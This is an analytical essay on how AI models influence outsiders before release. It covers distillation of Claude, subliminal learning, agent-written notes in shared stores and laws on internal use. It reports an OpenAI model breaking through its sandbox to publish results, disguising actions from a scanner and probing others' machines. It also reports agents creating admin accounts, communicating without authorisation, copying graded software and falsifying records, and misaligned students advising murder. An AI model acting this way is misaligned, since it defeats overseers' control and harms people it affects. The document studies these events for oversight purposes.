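DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a completed answer. A student model trained on such explanations can learn the method as well as the result. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and a developer can use such grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. A grade is a few characters long, so limiting the length of answers would hardly affect this use.

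All of this comes from Anthropic, the accuser. Its account includes no reply from the three companies, and it lists kinds of evidence, such as network addresses and account details, without publishing the evidence. Some of the claims are specific enough to be embarrassing if they were wrong, including one that account details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But Anthropic also has a policy interest in the accusation. It supports American limits on chip exports to China, which critics say Chinese progress has proved a failure. Anthropic argues that copying explains much of that progress. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported that the accusation added to American concerns about Chinese firms gaining an improper edge.

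Anthropic can count its own traffic, so its totals are probably about right, although deciding which exchanges were copying takes judgement. Anthropic gives no measurement of how much the three companies' models improved.

### Whether a weaker copy matters

A student model trained on a teacher model's outputs is usually weaker than the teacher, and it learns mainly what the person doing the copying thought to ask about. By the time the student is ready, the teacher's owner may have a better model. Copying therefore matters little if only the best model is dangerous.

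Copies of a model may not stay weaker than the original. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* says that developers can already reproduce most or all of a model's performance with little compute by training a weaker model to imitate it. Imitating skills that the original learned through reinforcement learning takes far less compute than repeating the reinforcement learning.

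A copy can also be worse than the original and still be better than any model the public can use. If the original is two years ahead, a copy that loses half of that lead puts the public a year ahead of where it would have been. Anthropic expects illicit copies to lack the original's safeguards, which is plausible because a copier wants useful answers and has no reason to collect refusals.

The objection is stronger for a sealed site, where outsiders can't send prompts. If the forty researchers on the imaginary cluster each asked 25 questions a day, they would need about 44 years to produce 16 million exchanges. But they would reach DeepSeek's 150,000 in five months, and agents that run day and night produce text much faster. An employee who left with the logs would have a useful training set without accessing the weights.

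A company that does sell access can look for patterns that suggest copying, such as tens of thousands of near-identical requests for a careful data analysis from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Any one of those requests would look innocent on its own. Anthropic says it has built software to detect such patterns, shares warning signs with other laboratories and cloud providers, and has tightened its checks on the types of account that copiers abused most. It caught MiniMax while the copying was still going on. But when Anthropic released a new model during that period, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

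Anthropic is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for customers. This will be difficult, because models can usually learn from any explanation that is clear enough for a person to learn from.

### Traits hidden in numbers

A copier at least intends to pass on what the teacher can do. A student can also pick up traits that nobody meant to pass on and that don't appear anywhere in the text it learns from. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect, *subliminal learning*, in a 2025 preprint and published the study in Nature in April 2026. The basic experiment has five steps:

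1. The researchers give a teacher model a standing instruction to love owls.
2. They ask it to continue short lists of numbers, such as 192, 437, 362.
3. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They train a student on the remaining lists. The student starts as the same model as the teacher but never sees the instruction about owls.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, using many different phrasings.

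Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that student models trained on numbers from a teacher model with a favourite animal or tree mentioned that favourite more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent when the teacher had no favourite. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for this experiment, and found the effect again when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers.

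The researchers also tried a *misaligned* teacher, one whose behaviour conflicts with what its developers intend. They removed numbers with bad associations from its lists, but the student still gave harmful answers. When a user said she was fed up with her husband, one student gave the advice that Live Science used as its title, *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*. In another answer, a student proposed ending suffering by eliminating humanity.

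The effect mainly appears when teacher and student are the same underlying model. IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* describes how lists from GPT-4.1 nano, a small version of GPT-4.1, passed a trait to another copy of the same model. The same lists did not pass the trait to Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

This condition makes subliminal learning an unlikely side effect of the campaigns against Claude, assuming the Chinese companies trained their own models. The risk is greater within one company, where a new version often starts from the same weights as the old one. Redwood Research notes that distillation takes especially few resources when the student is the teacher's original base model, which is also the case in which hidden traits pass most easily.

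### Why a student follows its teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why the starting point matters. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives a simplified version. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights, and suppose the teacher's training changed them by a small amount Δ, to θ₀ + Δ. Let J be a table of how much each output changes per small change in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about JΔ.

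The student starts at θ₀, and its training pushes its outputs towards the teacher's. Its first small step is

s = η JᵀJΔ

where η is a positive number that sets the size of the step. Multiplying this step by the teacher's change shows whether the two point in the same direction:

Δ · s = η ‖JΔ‖²

The right-hand side is a positive number times a square, so it can't be negative. The student's first step therefore goes at least partly in the teacher's direction, unless the teacher's change didn't affect the outputs, in which case the student doesn't move. If one small training step increased the teacher's preference for owls, a small enough step in roughly the same direction increases the student's too.

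The formula doesn't depend on what the outputs are about, so lists of numbers can work as well as essays on owls. But the student and teacher must share the same starting weights. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the result is no longer a square and can be negative. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a structural explanation, in which the student can recover the right preference from a shift in the numbers only if its network links the two the way the teacher's does.

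Zhang and Chen demonstrated the effect with a small teacher network trained to recognise handwritten digits. Besides its ten outputs for the digits, the teacher had six with no assigned meaning, which *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) calls ghost outputs. A student network learned only to match those six outputs on random noise. It never saw a digit or a label during this training, yet it became almost as good as its teacher at reading digits.

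The theorem guarantees much less than this experiment achieved. It covers one small training step, while real training takes thousands. Zhang and Chen found that the student recovered a smaller share of the teacher's ability once the teacher had moved far from the starting point. The theorem also assumes a teacher whose weights have changed, but the owl-loving teacher had only received an instruction, so the theorem explains that experiment by analogy at best.

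The student also needs enough of the teacher's outputs to pick up its hidden mistakes. In another of Zhang and Chen's experiments, the teacher had learned to confuse trousers with sandals, and the student had access only to its answers about handwritten digits. The student made the hidden mistake about 41 per cent as often as the teacher in one small, simple network, but almost never in small convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images.

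### How dependable the effect is

In June 2026 two papers suggested that subliminal learning was fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Qwen's default instruction gives the model its name and calls it a helpful assistant. When they used this instruction in both training and testing, the student mentioned wolves in up to 50 per cent of its answers. An instruction that called the model ChatGPT instead raised this to as much as 98 per cent. When they removed either instruction for the test, the rate fell to about 13 per cent at most, close to the untrained model's 9 per cent. They found no effect in Meta's Llama 3.1.

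LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a training method that saves computing resources by freezing a model's weights and training a small add-on instead. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and attributed the effect to LoRA. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise reports that training all the weights did not pass on the trait in any of three open models.

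Five months later, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that the earlier experiments had mostly used too little data. Students were trained on 25,800 lists of numbers from a cat-loving teacher. A student with all its weights trained named the cat as its favourite animal 3 per cent of the time, while one trained with the smallest possible LoRA add-on did so 87 per cent of the time. With 500,000 lists, the trait was strong in both kinds of student. Repeating a small set of lists many times did not have the same effect as adding new ones.

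Feng and colleagues suspect that the trait is a simple change that explains all the lists at once. A student can memorise the lists instead if it has plenty of freedom and few examples, but if it has little freedom, or too many lists to memorise, it has to learn the simpler change.

The headline figure for each student comes from the training speed that brought out the trait most strongly, leaving out students that no longer wrote sensible text. These figures therefore show what can happen, and an ordinary training run may pass on less of the trait. But half a million examples is a modest number for a company, so the need for more data offers little protection. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found that the effect grew with more data, in models that handle images.

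It is less clear how much this matters for serious traits. Cloud and colleagues accept that favourite animals and trees are simple traits. Feng and colleagues cite a later preprint that reports the transfer of learned skills and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger switches on), but still consider the transfer of complex behaviour an open question. The misaligned students are the best reason for concern so far. They also show that the objection about weak copies doesn't address this danger, because a student can be much worse than its teacher at mathematics and still inherit its tendency to recommend murder.

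### Filtering what a student learns from

Changing the form of the training data works better than deleting suspicious words, which doesn't help when the data contains only numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* cites earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal that carries traits from one model to another. A company could have an unrelated model rewrite every answer before using it for training. That would suit ordinary prose, but rewriting a program or a proof can break it, and any rewriting model might add traits of its own.

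In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary questions while favouring, for instance, the United Kingdom. Researchers remove every answer that mentions the country, and an AI judge told what to look for removes answers that show the preference more subtly. The preference still reaches the student, sometimes when the student is a different model from the teacher. According to Feng and colleagues, later investigators found that the remaining answers contained faint traces of the preference, which people and AI judges could often spot. This makes the result less mysterious, but the filter still missed those traces.

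The teacher can also influence a student by selecting its training data rather than writing it. Feng and colleagues tested a method in which an owl-loving model scores pairs of answers from an existing collection, and the student trains on the pairs that the model's preference explains best. In several of these experiments, the student picked up the preference even though the teacher had only selected the text. A closed model that only sorts other people's writing into "keep" and "discard" could therefore still influence a student.

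The most reliable precaution is probably to train the student from different starting weights. This greatly reduces the subliminal signal, though Feng and colleagues found weak transfer even between different models. It also rules out the cheapest kind of distillation, so companies will be tempted to skip this precaution.

A company can also test the student afterwards, but a direct question may miss the trait. When asked for a favourite animal, many of the students that Feng and colleagues trained answered "Qwen", the name of their own model, but they still brought up the teacher's favourite when asked for a short story. The trait is much harder to find if the tester doesn't know what to look for. Feng and colleagues add that the same data can be nearly harmless with one training method and pass on a trait strongly with another. A site that releases data cannot know which method a stranger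 will use, so only the people training the student can run the decisive test.

### Notes left for later agents

Agents can also influence later models through files they leave behind, as OpenAI's agents did in the company's package store. OpenAI dates the first agent-written file there to 20 April, about three weeks before the first note asking other agents for help.

OpenAI later found similar behaviour in its training runs. An agent would save something in a shared service, often as a reminder to itself or to test how the service worked. Other agents sometimes found these files, concluded that other agents were present and began using the service to work together. When this helped them score well, reinforcement learning strengthened the habit.

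OpenAI was still training models while the notes were in use. Rebuilding the store in early July did not change those models' weights, and on 8 July agents running on them found a new way to leave notes in it.

OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant during the run, but more serious cases, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this training probably made a message board a more obvious idea. It also suspects that the habit grew out of practice with an official tool for working in groups. Both explanations could be true, and to distinguish between them, researchers could train two copies of a model, give only one a shared store during training, and count the notes each leaves afterwards.

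Agents can also use leftover files without any such training. Some of those that gained administrator access on 19 July ran on a different internal model, and only had to read what earlier runs had left in the store. Such material can be useful to any sufficiently capable agent, whatever its weights, and a stronger model may do more with it than the one that left it. A note can be dangerous without reproducing any of its author's abilities, so the weakness of copies doesn't reduce this risk.

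Leftover files are easier to deal with than subliminal signals. A company can give each run its own empty storage and erase it afterwards, though this takes more storage and makes runs slower to start. Scanning a shared store for odd files is less reliable, because the July notes took a different form from those in May. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

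A habit that training has put into a model's weights needs different treatment. OpenAI plans to filter AI-written training data that could reinforce bad behaviour, and to test models that it uses only internally or as teachers for distillation. It also plans to set thresholds at which staff must correct or stop a training run. These measures are sensible, but a threshold works only if somebody has thought of the behaviour beforehand. OpenAI found the rise in serious cases by searching old transcripts after the attack, when it knew what to look for.

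Agents had also put files on public websites, where OpenAI has less control over them. Developers collect training text from the web, so a file that stays up could end up in another company's training data. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the subliminal learning study for Nature, told Live Science that people planting malicious data online for AI to train on was already a "very real, immediate and growing problem". For the largest AI companies, he thought accidents were more likely than misuse.

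### A model that helps build its successor

Companies increasingly use their models to build new ones. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude had produced more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's shared software in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In September Anthropic added that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

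Anthropic measured all of this itself and used its own models to rate how much of the research Claude led. Anthropic sells a coding assistant, so it benefits from a high figure, and its models may overrate work that resembles their own. Even if the true share in August were half the reported figure, it would still have risen from under 1 per cent to 13 per cent in six months. Outside researchers could check the figure by rating a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the model's ratings.

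The share of code Claude writes is a poor guide to who makes the decisions, because an engineer can choose an experiment in one sentence and let Claude write a thousand lines to run it. Feng and colleagues, for example, report that in their study of hidden influence between models they used AI tools, mainly Claude, to write code, run experiments under their direction and help interpret the results, but not to propose or refine hypotheses. They also say they reviewed all the AI-assisted work.

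Review becomes harder as the volume of code grows. If a company's engineers write as much code as before but their code is now a fifth of the total, the company has five times as much to check. It can hire more reviewers, read less carefully or have a model do the reading, preferably a different model from the one that wrote the code.

Besides writing code for its successor, a model can write training examples, decide which web pages to include in the training data, and grade the new model's answers during training. A company might keep a model closed because it is too dangerous to release, then use it to do all of this for a model it sells. Customers would never use the closed model, but its work would have affected every answer they got. The successor is an adjacent system from the start, even if it runs on the same cluster.

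The successor is also likely to be stronger than the model that helped build it, so the objection about weak copies does not apply here. A flaw in a model with limited abilities could reappear in one that can do far more with it. Live Science quotes a warning from Cloud and colleagues that data from a misaligned model might pass the misalignment on to later versions, even if developers carefully remove overt signs of it. Training the successor from new starting weights should reduce the subliminal part of this risk, but it does not protect against a biased grader or a faulty line in the training software.

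People will catch many of these faults, especially ones that make the new model worse at its job. A fault that leaves test scores unchanged or improves them is much harder to notice. In one of OpenAI's training runs, an agent asked to recreate a piece of software found a way to reach the original and copied it. The grader rewarded the copy, so training strengthened the behaviour.

Cloud and colleagues suggest that safety tests may have to cover where a model and its training data came from, as well as how the model behaves. A company would then have to record which model wrote each training example, set each grade and changed each part of the training software. If investigators found a hidden trait by other means, they could use these records to identify which later models to examine. The company could also train a small version of the successor twice, once with the closed model's contributions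 and once without, and compare the results. This would take extra computing time and could miss traits that appear only in larger models. The comparison also gets harder each year, because a company whose model writes most of its code will struggle to find a version of its software that the model hasn't worked on.

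## Internal use, restricted access and the law

A company can withhold a model from all customers while its own staff and agents use it constantly. It can also share the model with a few dozen chosen organisations, or release it to everyone with some abilities blocked. In each case, the model is neither sealed nor fully released. Many duties in AI law begin only when a company supplies a model to somebody else, so the models outsiders know least about tend to be the least regulated.

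### The model that published its own result

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI let some of its staff use a model built to work on its own for very long periods. The model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how it also misbehaved in ways the company's tests had not caught.

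One of the model's tasks was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better way to reduce the size of the training steps during a run. The researchers had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but it instead followed the contest's instructions to submit them publicly on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked outside access, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness, got through and published the result.

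The conflicting instructions are a partial excuse for choosing the wrong place to post. They don't excuse breaking through a barrier to get there.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it. One came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. Opus found the submission and built on it, so a model that no outsider could use had improved the work of a competitor's model.

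In another task, the model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and it tried to get those solutions from the server that ran the evaluation. A scanner blocked its first attempt. The model then disguised what the scanner was looking for, and openly wrote that it was doing so to avoid detection. OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time was not enough, because a sequence of actions can be unacceptable even when each step looks acceptable.

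OpenAI paused internal access and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained this model to remember them better. It also built a monitor that reads each whole session and can pause it until the user has looked at it. The company then resumed limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the new safeguards.

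The evidence that the safeguards work is fairly thin. OpenAI replayed a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved, and the safeguards caught considerably more than before. But a replay doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour, and OpenAI itself judged everything the safeguards missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model tried to log in to other employees' machines without a good reason. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it was allowed to stop on its machine, and the command did no damage only because it timed out.

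OpenAI published this account on the day it contacted Hugging Face about the credentials its agents had stored. Those agents had been running in research tests, which OpenAI's monitors did not fully cover. Internal use includes both employees' sessions and automated tests, and a company can watch the sessions closely while leaving the tests poorly guarded.

### Chosen partners and restricted functions

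In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided against a general release. It offered the model to defenders first, so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. The eleven initial partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access.

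These figures are for organisations, not people. If 50 organisations each gave accounts to 20 engineers, 1,000 people outside Anthropic could use the model.

Later that month, Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview without permission through the systems of one of Anthropic's contractors. The group reportedly avoided using it for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the problem extended beyond the contractor. Nobody reported that the weights had left, so only the access boundary failed. When a model is dangerous mainly because of what users might do with it, that boundary is the most important one, and here it depended on the contractor's security as well as Anthropic's.

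On 1 September, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level on its scale of dangerous capabilities. It then began a wider release of a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and restricted the full cyber functions to a small group of testers.

Having Astra refuse to write attack software restricts ordinary users much less than withholding Mythos Preview did. A translator or a chemist loses nothing from those refusals, but couldn't use Mythos Preview while it was withheld. However, anyone with an Astra account can try to get around its refusals, whereas an attacker first had to gain access to Mythos Preview.

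### Whether internal use is already deployment

Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that governments should pay attention to AI systems before they are released. A company usually uses its best model internally first, where it may have access to source code, computing power and other models, possibly with fewer safeguards than a product would have. As companies use these models for AI research, each one helps to build the next, and the gap between the models companies have and those outsiders know about can widen unnoticed.

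Stix and colleagues feared that developers could lose control of a system that was doing their research, or that a company could quietly gain enough power to threaten democratic institutions. They proposed rules on who may use which model internally and for what, a body inside each company to oversee that use, and confidential reports to governments.

The events of 2026 support the claim that a model can affect outsiders before its release. Neither the contest entry nor the Hugging Face attack depended on a customer using the model. The claim about a hidden and widening gap is harder to check because the companies hold most of the evidence.

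The main objection to strict rules on internal use is that they would make models harder to test. For example, OpenAI's tests missed the faults in its long-running model, and limited use by employees revealed them. If a law had required proof of safety before any employee could use the model, OpenAI would have lost its best way of finding the faults. Such a law would also be awkward to apply, because a training run produces many intermediate versions of a model, and researchers have to run some of them to see whether the training is working.

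This is a strong objection to banning internal use before a full safety review, but it gives little reason not to regulate how internal use happens. OpenAI learned from its model because it limited access, kept records and could stop the work. A law could require all three without slowing the research much. The objection also slightly overstates the value of internal use, since a team told to attack the sandbox might have found its weakness before the model did, without anyone publishing anything.

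It would make sense for a law on internal use to apply once a model can run code unattended on a network with any outside connection, whether the company calls the work a test, research or ordinary use. Existing laws use different thresholds. The number of users would be a poor basis, because a thousand employees asking a model about their holiday allowance are less dangerous than one agent left running over a weekend with passwords to a shared cluster.

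### Where the laws draw the line

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that place a general-purpose model on the market. Article 3 defines placing on the market as first making the model available on the Union market, for payment or for free. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before that point. According to one of the Act's recitals, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or a service" to others, as long as people's rights are unaffected. Recitals explain a law but do not create duties themselves.

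A model that never leaves the building is therefore mostly outside the Act, but the word "essential" leaves some room for argument. Suppose a company uses a closed model to write training examples for the model it sells and to grade that model's answers. A regulator might call this work essential if the company could not have made its product without the closed model. The company would reply that customers only ever use the product. The company's argument seems stronger, because the Act deals with models that are on the market, which the closed model is not.

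Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, companies that intend to sell a model should assess its most serious risks throughout its life, including before release. A company that never plans to sell the model can avoid this obligation.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, directly addresses internal use. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online archive copy of the law, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. The definition excludes sharing a model mainly so that an outsider can help develop or evaluate it. Mythos Preview's partners received the model to use on their own software, so that release would probably count as deployment even though the public was excluded.

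The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company with annual revenue above $500 million that trains such a model must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The framework must explain how the company reviews its safeguards before it deploys a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". It must also cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers.

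Every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law therefore covers models used only inside the company, but the public learns little about them. A company must publish its detailed report on a new model only when it deploys the model, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. An analysis from the California Legislature lists this exemption among the changes made to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

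It is reasonable to keep some of this confidential, since a full description of how a model gets around its monitors could help an attacker. The law's wording is a bigger weakness than the confidentiality, because it does not define "extensively". The state also receives summaries of "any assessment", so what it learns depends heavily on which assessments a company's own framework requires.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to comply with the Californian law and the EU code, illustrates the problem. The framework applies the company's risk process to models that outsiders can use. It also applies the process "in some cases" to internal models, for the risk that a model gets around its overseers. The law gives that risk as one example of the risks of internal use, but OpenAI's sentence appears to cover no others, such as a thief inside the company using an unreleased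 model to plan an attack. The sentence may just be badly drafted, because other parts of the framework deal with insiders and require approval for continued development and internal use. But OpenAI does not explain which cases it means by "some cases", and an outsider would need to know that to hold the company to its framework.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, with exceptions for training and testing. Later amendments brought the law much closer to California's. Deployment now means supplying a model to a third party, but large developers must still address internal use in their published frameworks. The law therefore covers models kept in-house indirectly, much as California's does. New York requires developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with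 California's usual 15 days.

A laboratory with nothing to sell could avoid many of these duties. California requires a framework and summaries only from companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A company following Safe Superintelligence's original plan could spend billions of dollars, train a model far above the computing threshold and use it internally for years without reaching that revenue. It would still have to report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But it would not have to publish a framework or send the state anything about internal use, even though its model might be the most advanced in the world. A threshold based on spending would cover such a company.

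### Rules that companies set themselves

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a stricter voluntary rule. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. Containment is therefore a condition of building a Critical model, even if nobody intends to release it.

The rule works only if OpenAI recognises in time that a model has reached the Critical level. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, a model is Critical for cyber offence if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI first classified a model as Critical on 1 September. In July, when its agents used unknown flaws to break into another company, none of its models had that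 label, so the stricter rule did not apply. Either those models were below Critical and the threshold is too high to trigger protection during development, or OpenAI classified at least one of them too late.

OpenAI makes some allowance for such mistakes. It treats a test result as a minimum for what a model can do, and has sometimes assumed that a model had crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. Its measures for loss of control, the risk most relevant to a model in a closed facility, are less developed. The company calls these measures exploratory and expects them to change, except for those concerning AI that improves itself.

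OpenAI has also proposed *safety cases* for training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. A developer can support a release with tests of the finished model, but before training it has to rely on the isolation of the cluster, the quality of the monitoring and the behaviour of earlier models. That is harder, but it would force the developer to write down assumptions that can later turn out to be false. A safety case for the July tests would presumably have included the assumption that agents could not use the package store to reach the internet, and anyone who had seen the notes in May could have objected to it.

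The value of a safety case depends on who can reject it. In September 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. OpenAI promised to match the commitment, and by December it had announced what the blog thezvi called "at least some form of embedded evaluators".

Evaluators inside a company can see things that outsiders can't. The METR and Redwood pilot found that some of OpenAI's agent traffic was not eligible for monitoring, which nobody could have learned by testing a released product. But the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) notes that the companies can limit evaluators' access or stop using evaluators.

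Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She cites the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. Evaluators who can only write a report depend on the company to act on it. They would be far more useful if they could order a pause, or at least report to a regulator that could.

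### Federal law at the end of 2026

According to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI at the start of December. President Trump's executive order of 2 June provides for voluntary testing. Developers may give the government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licences or permits.

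Review under the order at least happens before a model's first outside partners get it, rather than before the public does. Mythos Preview would have reached that point in April, months before anyone could call it generally available. But a model that the company never shares with a partner would not trigger a review.

The most relevant bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It uses "deploy" in much the same sense as California's law, but it would require large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether to use a model internally, as well as whether to deploy it. California's law requires an explanation of internal-use decisions only when the use is extensive.

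The bill also has a broader definition of a critical safety incident.

| Event | Critical safety incident in California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident in the FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or alteration of the weights, or unauthorised access to them | Only if it results in death or injury | Yes |
| Loss of control of a model | Only if it causes death or injury | Yes |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
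| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this | Only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, and nobody has reported damage anywhere near $1 billion, so under California's definition it would qualify only as deception. Some agents did falsify records of their actions, but lawyers could argue about whether a hacking test was "designed to elicit" that behavior, and about how much the falsification raised the risk of a catastrophe. The attack would be much easier to classify as loss of control under the federal definition. But that definition does not say what "loss of control" means, so a company could still claim that it had control because it was able to switch the agents off once it noticed them.

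The bill's strongest powers would apply in an emergency. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model after a written finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The government could therefore stop work on a model that had never left its facility. The Secretary would first have to know about the model, which is one reason reports on internal use matter even if officials rarely act on them.

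For the largest developers, the FRONTIER Act would add assessments by licensed, independent verification organisations. An organisation could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. This would give assessors a good reason to report problems. It could also encourage them to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make it hard for the developer to tell which ones to fix first.

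The bill defines acceptable protection as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That would be hard to judge for any model, and especially for an internal one, because the company would supply nearly all the evidence about its benefits and risk. Like California's law, the bill makes its main duties depend on revenue. A developer would have to earn more than $50 million over three years and spend at least $1 billion on AI, so a laboratory with no sales might still be exempt.

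After the July attack, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act. The August report said he also wanted a committee session in September to work on the bill. The midterm elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let states keep stricter laws. The full text was still not public ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

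The new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). This is closer to Stix and colleagues' concern than anything in the original definitions, because an AI model used to build other models may never have customers. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

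If states can keep stricter laws, someone has to decide which law is stricter. California requires regular summaries about internal use, while the federal bill counts more events as incidents, so a company could reasonably ask which one protects people more.

Other proposals depend more on release. The American AI Security Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced on 10 November, would make developers give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before their first release. The review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. MeriTalk reports that a company could release its model if the government missed the deadline. The review would do little about a model that a company uses only to build other models.

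Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Because the pause would cover development, a company could not avoid it by keeping its model in a closed facility. Representative Ted Lieu plans to push a narrower bill that would require companies to be able to shut down their AI systems.

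None of these is likely to become law quickly. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours thinks an AI bill could reach that. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. With 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives, even if every Democrat voted in favour. 80,000 Hours expects more from measures that both parties already like, provisions attached to the annual defence bill, and hearings at which company staff would have to answer questions under oath. Hearings don't need the president's signature, and they could reveal a good deal about internal use that companies can now choose not to publish.

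The government would also need people to enforce a law. The federal centre that tests AI models has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. In September, Trump asked the leading companies to police themselves under a voluntary agreement but did not say how his administration would check that they did. To issue an emergency order against an unreleased model, the government would need officials who could understand the evidence within days. A centre that small would struggle to supply them while doing its ordinary testing.

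## When a closed system stops being closed

An official who orders a company to keep a model closed, or to close it again, needs a way to tell whether the company has obeyed. Current laws mostly address whether the company has supplied the model to somebody else, which is only part of the problem. Each of the four boundaries suggests its own test, and the same system often counts as closed under one test but not under another.

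### One test for each boundary

A system has stopped being closed:

- by the *reach test*, if it can reach a machine outside;
- by the *copy test*, if a copy of it, or a model derived from it, exists outside;
- by the *user test*, if someone beyond the named group can use it;
- by the *effects test*, if its outputs change things outside that nobody can check or undo.

Passing the reach test often means only that nobody has found a route out yet. The test seems the easiest to apply, because an inspector can sit at the cluster and try to connect to the internet. But an inspector who tried this from OpenAI's sandboxes in early July 2026 would probably have found no connection, and agents still got out through a shared service.

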